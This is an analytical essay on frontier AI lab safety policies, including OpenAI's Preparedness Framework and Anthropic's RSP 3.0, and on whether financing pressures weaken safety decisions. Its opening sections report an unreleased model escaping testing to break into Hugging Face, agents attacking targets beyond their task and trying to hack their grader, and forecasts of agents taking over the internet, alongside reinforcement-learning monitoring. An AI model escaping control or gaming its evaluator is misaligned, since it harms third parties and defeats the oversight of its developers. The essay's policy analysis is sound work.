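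OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this provision. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a safeguard is sufficient, and OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight that risk received. OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees their decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model.

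### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to work out that response in the summer of 2026, after one of its unreleased models escaped during testing and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

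OpenAI also found that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on August 8 that the company had paused some internal work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. By then it had put its largest training run on hold. It had also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on models it was preparing for release.

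The lasting cost is monitoring. OpenAI now checks every token that its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. Constantin reports that this adds roughly 20 percent to the compute required. This cost will grow with the training runs, unlike the fixed amount of compute that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023.

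On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and needed stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it announced the rewrite only after it thought Astra might have done so. The threshold still led OpenAI to slow an important product while it was competing closely with Anthropic, and before it was certain that the model qualified.

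By contrast, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, as it streamlined before a stock market listing. OpenAI denied this and said that specialists in each area reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now lead the work on biological and cyber risks. That could make it harder to see how the risks combine, but apparently nobody lost a job, so the reorganization is weak evidence that OpenAI cut safety work to please investors.

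### Anthropic ends its unilateral pause

Anthropic had relaxed parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) before 2026. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company extended the time allowed between full tests from three months to six. It also stopped automatically requiring stricter safeguards for a model able to survive and copy itself. Such a model would instead prompt further tests and faster preparation. But the company kept its promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

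Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, changed that promise.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Anthropic needs adequate safeguards before it trains or releases one | Anthropic follows its own plan, and recommends stricter safeguards to the whole industry |
| Pausing | Required if the safeguards are not ready | Promised only in two situations that depend on rivals |
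| Safeguards for future models | A set of requirements for each safety level | A strong argument that the risk is low, with no fixed list |
| Regular publications | Reports on individual models | A safety roadmap, and a report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Changing the policy | The board decides after consulting the trust | The same |

For familiar dangers, Anthropic's own plan differs little from its recommendations. Anthropic will maintain or improve the protections that stop its models from helping people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons, and it expects these protections to meet the standard it recommends to everyone.

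The gap between what Anthropic thinks safety requires and what it has promised is largest for the models it considers most dangerous, those that could do the work of top research teams. It recommends that any developer of such a model show that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including foreign states that steal it and the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to start ambitious security projects, keep central records of all important development work, test its models' behavior and publish what it finds. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that advanced.

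### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic argued that the old policy had partly worked. It had built better filters against weapons requests to meet its own rules, and in May 2025 it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks.

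Anthropic gave three reasons why the policy would not work for stronger models. First, tests had been inconclusive. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before such trials could finish. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. Third, some protections might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organization RAND has described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

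Anthropic could have kept the pause promise and defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. In February 2026, nine months after the ASL-3 safeguards took effect, the higher levels were still largely undefined. This was not necessarily a breach, because in 2024 Anthropic had changed what the levels meant. But the company had put off the hardest part of the policy until it decided that it could not carry out that part alone.

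Anthropic's central argument in the new policy is that safety depends on the whole industry. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen".

The argument is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, Anthropic does little good by withholding an equally capable one. The argument is weaker for accidents, because each developer adds its own chance of losing control of a model. If three laboratories each have an independent 2 percent chance of a catastrophic accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 5.9 percent. If one laboratory stops, that chance falls to 4 percent, unless the others speed up or become more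 careless as a result.

Anthropic did not mention investors among its reasons for the change. It raised $30 billion that same month, but this does not prove a connection. The original pause promise had not deterred Amazon from investing in 2023, though a pause seemed remote then and Anthropic had much less revenue to lose. In its new policy, Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities" and presents its safety roadmap as a way to protect that work.

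### The roadmap, the reports and the reviewers

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on. One goal is to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic will try not to lower a goal just because it cannot reach it, but missing a goal does not stop a release.

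In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to explain how dangerous its models are and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve the report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This gives the trustees a direct say in some decisions about models, which their Class T share does not. But the board only has to consult the trustees before changing the policy, so it could take this power away without their consent.

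Anthropic must get outside review of a report only when two conditions are met. First, the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic judges could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Second, Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. Reviewers then get a nearly complete copy and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they are free to criticize it as long as they protect confidential information.

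None of Anthropic's models met the definition in February 2026, but they may have been close by November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's definition specifies a doubling, although METR may have measured from a different starting pace.

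OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level by, for example, making AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified safeguards. Reaching Anthropic's threshold leads mainly to more work, disclosure and review.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

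An appendix to the RSP contains what remains of the pause commitment.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that its risks are contained | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
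| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which several labs are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that case. Amodei has since written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead. It would also struggle to get strong evidence about every rival's safeguards, especially abroad.

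OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point, on paper. OpenAI keeps its full requirements until it has confirmed that a rival has acted carelessly, and it must announce any reduction. Anthropic adopted its weaker unilateral plan in advance, but if it cites the danger posed by rivals to justify going ahead with a high-risk model, it must publish its reasoning about them, and two bodies must approve that reasoning.

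### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, less than seven months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

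Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident itself is well documented, and METR investigated it. The forecast is Amodei's judgment, and he did not show how he arrived at the timeframe.

Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when thousands of people were calling for one, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's RSP had moved in the opposite direction. The company promised to pause when Amodei saw little use in slowing down, and withdrew the promise shortly before he decided that slowing down was necessary. The RSP would have stopped only Anthropic, at a danger threshold, whereas Amodei wants all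 companies to move more slowly, which is harder to arrange.

He published a second essay on November 30. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law based on five principles and described what Anthropic had already done. The two essays together contain these main proposals:

| Proposal | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each laboratory with access like an employee's | Anthropic has committed to this alone, and wants governments to require it of others |
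| A new frontier model may not help improve its successors for 14 days | Anthropic alone |
| The same wait lasts 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency can extend it | Lawmakers |
| Developers assess risks, and outsiders test and audit their models | Lawmakers, though Anthropic already does some of this |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress | Rival companies, with government help where such agreements are legally difficult |
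| Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate | Governments |

Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The White House has recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they comply with it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with him on both points.

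### How rivals and critics responded

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Musk replied to the September essay with "Dario is right" and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing its AI development. Neither response committed a company to anything, but they weaken the claim that no rival would cooperate, which was Anthropic's main reason for giving up the unilateral pause.

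In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that companies should not regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A coordinated slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position, and Amodei wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The proposal could still be sincere. It would also restrict Anthropic, since outside evaluators could report its failures and an agency could make it wait longer.

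Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. He admits that Anthropic's "race to the top" works best when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so having other companies copy them would not justify a faster race.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated how long the 14-day wait might delay people losing control of AI. If that happened after six more generations of models, and no progress was made during each wait, the total delay would be 84 days. On the same assumptions, the wait Amodei recommends for the law would cause a delay of 360 to 540 days. Both figures are probably too high, because researchers can keep working during the wait with the help of the previous model.

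Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days partly to pressure from investors, while Häggström attributes it to Anthropic's unwillingness to go further than its competitors. Häggström's explanation fits the February policy better, because Anthropic had already written that it could not follow its stricter recommendations alone. The two explanations are hard to separate, since investors would worry about a long wait mainly because rivals could use the time to overtake Anthropic.

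### What the delays and refusals cost

Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

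Anthropic has not published an estimate of the cost, but its accounts are enough for a rough one. Its revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion. If all of that growth depended on new models, releasing each model six weeks later would lower revenue by about 16 percent, or $2.8 billion in a quarter of that size. The real cost is probably smaller, because existing models also attract new customers and Anthropic, which was short of computing power, could use some of the idle chips to serve them. The cost would be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

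Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent, at $98.85, in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. That is weak evidence, because many things move a share price and the stock had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before. Anthropic had set the offer price 12 days before the announcement, so the offering probably does not show what buyers thought of the delay.

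The delay also went further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested, at least as Mowshowitz read it. In November Anthropic slowed down without waiting for the rest of the industry, though only for a few weeks.

Anthropic gave up potential sales in other ways in 2026. It restricted the release of its Claude Mythos Preview model, and The Straits Times reports that the company later paused the general release of new frontier models and held one back from full internal use. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term.

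The dispute with the Pentagon is the hardest case to reconcile with RSP 3.0, Anthropic's February policy, which implies that a company achieves little by giving something up if its rivals can cancel out the effect. Anthropic lost the military as a customer because it would not lift its limits on weapons and surveillance. Its three main rivals all made deals with the Pentagon, so the refusal did not keep the military from getting AI.

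## Do financial commitments constrain decisions about safety?

Anthropic owed about $900 billion for future computing when it postponed training its next model in November 2026. In 2024 it owed far less but did not invoke its promise to pause. This seems to contradict the idea that large obligations push a lab to hurry, but Anthropic's models also became much more dangerous in those two years, which gave it more reason to wait.

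### A claim that could fail

The hypothesis is that a laboratory with larger fixed financial obligations will delay its models less and spend less on safety than one with smaller obligations, if both face similar competition, consider their models equally dangerous and expect the same revenue from them. The hypothesis would fail if heavily committed laboratories waited as long as lightly committed ones that saw the same danger.

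Comparing frontier laboratories can't reliably show whether financial commitments constrain decisions about safety, because there are only a few laboratories, they differ in many ways, and they don't use a common definition when they report safety spending. But it is possible to assess how strong each potential financial influence on a decision is.

### Five ways money could influence a decision

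The most obvious financial commitments are fixed payments. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts the total value of seven of Anthropic's computing deals at $630 billion and reports that the company cannot cancel 70 percent of that. Anthropic owes the fixed payments whether or not it releases a model, so they are not in themselves a reason to release one. Its directors have to weigh the benefit of waiting against the revenue the company would lose, and the payments affect that choice only if a delay might leave the company unable to make them.

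Investors can also attach conditions to their money. SoftBank made $20 billion conditional on OpenAI's conversion, and Google tied some of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. No publicly known condition concerns the release of a particular model, but delaying a release could make Anthropic miss a revenue target. Investors who want more caution have less leverage. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) points out that outside shareholders can enforce the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if they have held at least 10 percent of certain voting shares for a year. At Anthropic's size, few investors could meet that requirement.

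A lab that will need more money next year has a reason to please investors even if no contract requires it. OpenAI's staff pursued $100 million of revenue in 2022 because they had heard that Microsoft's next investment depended on it. This pressure is hard to observe because a lab can do what it expects investors to want without being asked.

Employees who own shares lose money if a delay lowers the price, and they can threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, though over the firing of the chief executive rather than a delay. Listing the shares publicly could weaken or strengthen this threat, because employees who can sell their stock have less to fear from a later fall in the price but can also afford to quit.

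Fundraising also influences who makes the decisions. Investors are more likely to back founders who forecast enormous growth, and a leader who doubts the forecast is unlikely to sign contracts based on it. The people who later have to decide on a pause therefore tend to be those who expect it to cost the most. A comparison that holds beliefs equal would miss this effect of fundraising. Their forecasts may also be right. Todd scored recent predictions and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic about AI, but accurate revenue forecasts don't show that these leaders judge the dangers accurately.

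### What a six-month delay would cost Anthropic

Anthropic's filings contain enough detail for a rough estimate of how much revenue it would lose by pausing model releases. Suppose the company released no new model for six months from October 1, 2026, its quarterly revenue stayed at the third quarter's $16.96 billion, and growth then resumed where it had left off. The loss depends on how fast revenue would otherwise have grown.

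Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters through September 2027 would total $81.7 billion if growth kept slowing as sharply as it did in the third quarter, and $193.6 billion if growth stayed at that quarter's rate of 47 percent. The middle row of the table assumes that quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third.

| Growth without a delay | Four quarters' revenue without a delay | With a six-month delay | Revenue lost |
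|---|---|---|---|
| Slows sharply each quarter | $81.7 billion | $73.9 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Adds $5.4 billion each quarter | $121.8 billion | $84.0 billion | $37.8 billion |
| Stays at 47 percent a quarter | $193.6 billion | $95.3 billion | $98.3 billion |

The same delay costs more than twelve times as much in the last row as in the first. A laboratory that believes an ambitious forecast will therefore see a pause as very expensive, even if it has no debts. The last row is probably unrealistic for Anthropic. The company spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, $193.6 billion of revenue would take about $112 billion of compute, but EconoTimes reported that the company's contracts for those 12 months come to only $70.7 billion.

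Like the earlier estimate for a six-week delay, these figures assume that all growth comes from new models and that no customers leave for good.

### When a pause stops being affordable

A company can lose growth without running out of money. If the $70.7 billion covers all of Anthropic's computing for the year, the company's total costs would be about $89 billion, including roughly $18 billion for everything else. With a six-month delay, revenue would still be between $74 billion and $95 billion, so even in the worst of the three cases Anthropic would need only about $15 billion from savings.

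Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Mowshowitz gives $131 billion. The calculations here use $131.9 billion. With Tully's figure, Anthropic would run out of money about one or two months earlier.

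Neither figure should include money that investors have promised but not yet paid, because under US accounting rules a company cannot count an unused credit line or a future investment as cash. In June, Fortune reported that Amazon had committed to invest up to $20 billion more. That total probably combines Amazon's $5 billion investment option with its delivery-linked credit facility, which would then be worth about $15 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which means in May 2029. Google's remaining $10 billion depends on conditions that may include revenue targets. Anthropic therefore cannot rely on this money during a long pause, when the company would need it most.

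Anthropic would have about $249 billion in savings with the $117 billion it expected from its listing and the private share sale. The bills rise from $70.7 billion in the first year to an average of about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030. The next table shows how much of its savings Anthropic would use during a six-month pause in each period. The last column shows when the savings would run out if revenue changed in October 2026 and never recovered. It assumes that Anthropic cancels nothing, raises no more money and keeps its other costs at $18 billion a year.

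| Revenue compared with the third quarter of 2026 | Savings used in six months, before October 2027 | Savings used in six months, from October 2027 through 2030 | When savings run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $11 billion | $34 billion | After 2030, with about $8 billion left at the end of that year |
| Down 25 percent | $19 billion | $42 billion | Spring 2030 |
| Down 50 percent | $27 billion | $51 billion | Late summer 2029 |
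| No revenue | $44 billion | $68 billion | End of 2028 |

Anthropic can afford a six-month pause now, even if it loses half of its revenue. Sharma suggests that before any AI company's board approves a launch, the finance chief should model a 90-day delay. On these figures, that delay would use about $5 billion of Anthropic's savings if revenue held steady and $14 billion if it fell by half.

Without the listing, Anthropic's savings would run out ten months to more than a year and a half earlier. The sale of shares made a pause easier in this respect, because Anthropic never has to repay the money.

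The danger comes from a lasting loss of revenue combined with the later bills. Kahn notes that Anthropic may also have to cut its prices, which would reduce revenue even if customers used its models as much as before. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, by about March 2029 Anthropic could no longer afford another six-month pause. It would probably be constrained sooner, because suppliers and lenders would raise their prices long before it ran out of money.

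New contracts could also bring that date forward. Future payments on leases that had not yet begun grew by about $130 billion in the third quarter. If Anthropic added another $130 billion of payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, its savings would run out in late 2029 even with revenue unchanged. Mowshowitz expects the company to need more compute than it has ordered. Even if the directors who sign those contracts never discuss safety, they may limit what a later board can do.

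OpenAI is probably more exposed. It planned to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 through 2030, so it would need new investors even if every model came out on time. A delay would make investors harder to find, but OpenAI has not published the accounts needed to calculate how much harder.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have studied how financial pressure affects safety in industries with much longer records than AI. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose compared the profits and safety records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 through 1986. Airlines with lower profits later had higher rates of accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest among smaller carriers. An airline short of money can spend less on maintenance or training, usually without causing an accident for a while.

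An AI laboratory faces a similar temptation to shorten its tests. But Rose measured profits, not fixed obligations, and bad management may have made some airlines both unprofitable and unsafe. Airlines also had to meet government safety standards throughout the period. Their accidents were frequent enough to count, whereas an AI laboratory could have a perfect record until its first catastrophe.

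Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw came closer to testing the claim about obligations in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched the finances of American companies with injury records from individual workplaces. Injuries rose with a company's debt and fell when it received extra cash. To check whether money was the cause, they used a 2004 law that let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at an effective tax rate of about 5 percent instead of 35 percent. Injury rates fell at the companies that stood to gain, which had no obvious reason to become safer other than easier access to cash.

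This study is the best evidence that financial pressure can reduce spending on safety, and Anthropic's leases resemble debt because the payments are fixed. The problem could in one way be worse at an AI laboratory, because employers bear part of the cost of injuries through insurance, lost work and higher wages, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no connection to the company. But the effect depends on a shortage of cash, and Anthropic has more than it can spend in the next year. The study is more relevant to OpenAI, to smaller laboratories, and to Anthropic around 2029 if it grows more slowly than expected.

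Going public might change even a laboratory that has plenty of money. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) examined about 1,800 American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, some of which withdrew and stayed private. Weaker companies are more likely to withdraw, which would distort a direct comparison of the two groups. To isolate the effect of going public, Bernstein used Nasdaq movements in the two months after each filing. A fall in the market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

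Bernstein found that going public did not reduce the number of patents a company produced, but those patents received about 40 percent fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. Skilled inventors left, and the work of those who stayed became less important. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying technology from others.

Safety research could suffer in the same way, since much of it is uncertain and takes years to produce results. But the comparison is loose, because patents are not safety measures and most of the companies were tiny compared with Anthropic. Bernstein also found a smaller decline at companies where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Daniela Amodei as chair, and the founders control most of the general vote.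 They are unusually well protected from impatient shareholders, so shareholders' votes are unlikely to be the reason if Anthropic's safety research declines.

### A race without investors

Competition could produce all of this behavior even without financial commitments. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show how in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

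A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, so the second team can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, it has to reduce its own precautions to just under s − Δ, and it can then expect about s − Δ. It will do this whenever s − Δ is larger than s(1 − e), which means whenever s is larger than Δ / e. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to

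s = Δ / e

or 1, if the lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If the lead is 0.6, the chance falls to 25 percent.

The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model have no investors, debts or employees with shares, but they still neglect safety. This makes it harder to attribute a company's weak safety policy to its financing. The model also shows that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Amodei says the leading American companies are close in capability, and the model predicts few precautions when the lead is that small.

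The model leaves out a great deal. Real laboratories release many AI systems and can recover from losing one round, and some precautions improve a product without slowing its development. Financing could also affect the quantities in the formula. A laboratory that would go bankrupt if a rival won has more to lose, which has the same effect as greater enmity (e). If enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the lead stays at 0.2, the leader's precautions fall from 0.5 to 0.25. But money can also buy a larger lead. Competition and financing are hard to separate because laboratories raise money in order to compete.

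### What money buys

There is also a good case that money makes a laboratory safer. OpenAI's new monitoring of reinforcement learning adds roughly 20 percent to the compute required, which would be hard for a laboratory short of chips to spare. Most safety researchers can study the most capable models only by working at a company that can afford to train one. Rich laboratories can also keep safety staff who would otherwise go to a competitor.

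Money can also make a laboratory more independent. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms while its other business was growing quickly. A company close to bankruptcy would have found it much harder to give up a large customer. Success can also give a laboratory influence over its competitors. Anthropic's competitors adopted frameworks like its own within months of the first one, and a laboratory with few customers and no leading model would probably have influenced them less.

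Customers may pay for safety directly. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which need AI agents that follow instructions and don't damage their systems. Many of these customers can leave at short notice, so a serious accident could quickly cost the company a lot of money. Losing 25% of customer spending for a year would cost about $17 billion at the third quarter's level. The earlier estimate for the cost of a six-week delay was at most $2.8 billion in a quarter of that size. The delay would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a $17 billion accident by about 16 percentage points.

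This reasoning supports short delays better than long ones. A six-month delay would cost $37.8 billion in the middle case above, more than the accident itself. Customers also pay mainly to protect themselves. A bank will pay for an agent that doesn't leak its records, but it gains little by paying extra to lower the chance that a stranger uses the same model to build a weapon. Sharma recommends that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when a laboratory materially weakens a promised protection and, where possible, for a right to leave. If many large customers did that, a laboratory would have a financial reason to keep promises that currently cost it little to break.

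### The cases compared

The history of the laboratories offers several decisions to set against the claim. In each case, something other than financing could explain what happened.

| Case | Financing pressure | Decision | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Staff heard that Microsoft's next investment depended on revenue | Expanded sales | It finally had products that people wanted |
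| OpenAI, November 2023 | Staff had shares to sell, and Microsoft offered to hire them | Reinstated Altman | Staff were loyal, and the board explained itself badly |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2024 | Products and larger models competed for scarce chips | Refused its safety team's compute requests | Leaders preferred other safety research, or the team lost influence |
| OpenAI, 2025 | SoftBank made $20 billion depend on the conversion | Removed the profit caps | Existing owners also wanted larger returns |
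| Google, 2025 | None from outside investors | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card | Google feared losing users to rivals |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It was raising $30 billion | Ended its unilateral pause promise | It thought a lone pause would achieve little |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It needed revenue for its computing contracts | Refused the Pentagon's terms | Growth elsewhere made the loss bearable |
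| OpenAI, August 2026 | It was preparing for a listing | Paused some work on Astra | Another breach might have cost more than the delay |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | It owed $900.9 billion | Postponed training its next model | It had just raised enough money to wait |

OpenAI's conversion is the clearest case of financing changing a decision, because SoftBank put its condition in writing. But that decision concerned profits rather than safety, and OpenAI kept nonprofit control without losing the money. The refused compute requests are more closely related to safety, but no document connects them to an investor. Google's late model card shows that a lab can fall short in the same way without raising outside money. The three delays and refusals of 2026 are evidence against a strong version of the claim that financial commitments constrain safety decisions, though Anthropic and OpenAI made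 these decisions when they could still raise or earn large sums.

Anthropic may soon face a harder test of whether financial commitments constrain its safety decisions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company added a warning to its November filing that it may "imminently" meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting that definition would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company has the money to wait, but it would have to decide whether to do so in the same year that $70.7 billion of its bills come due.
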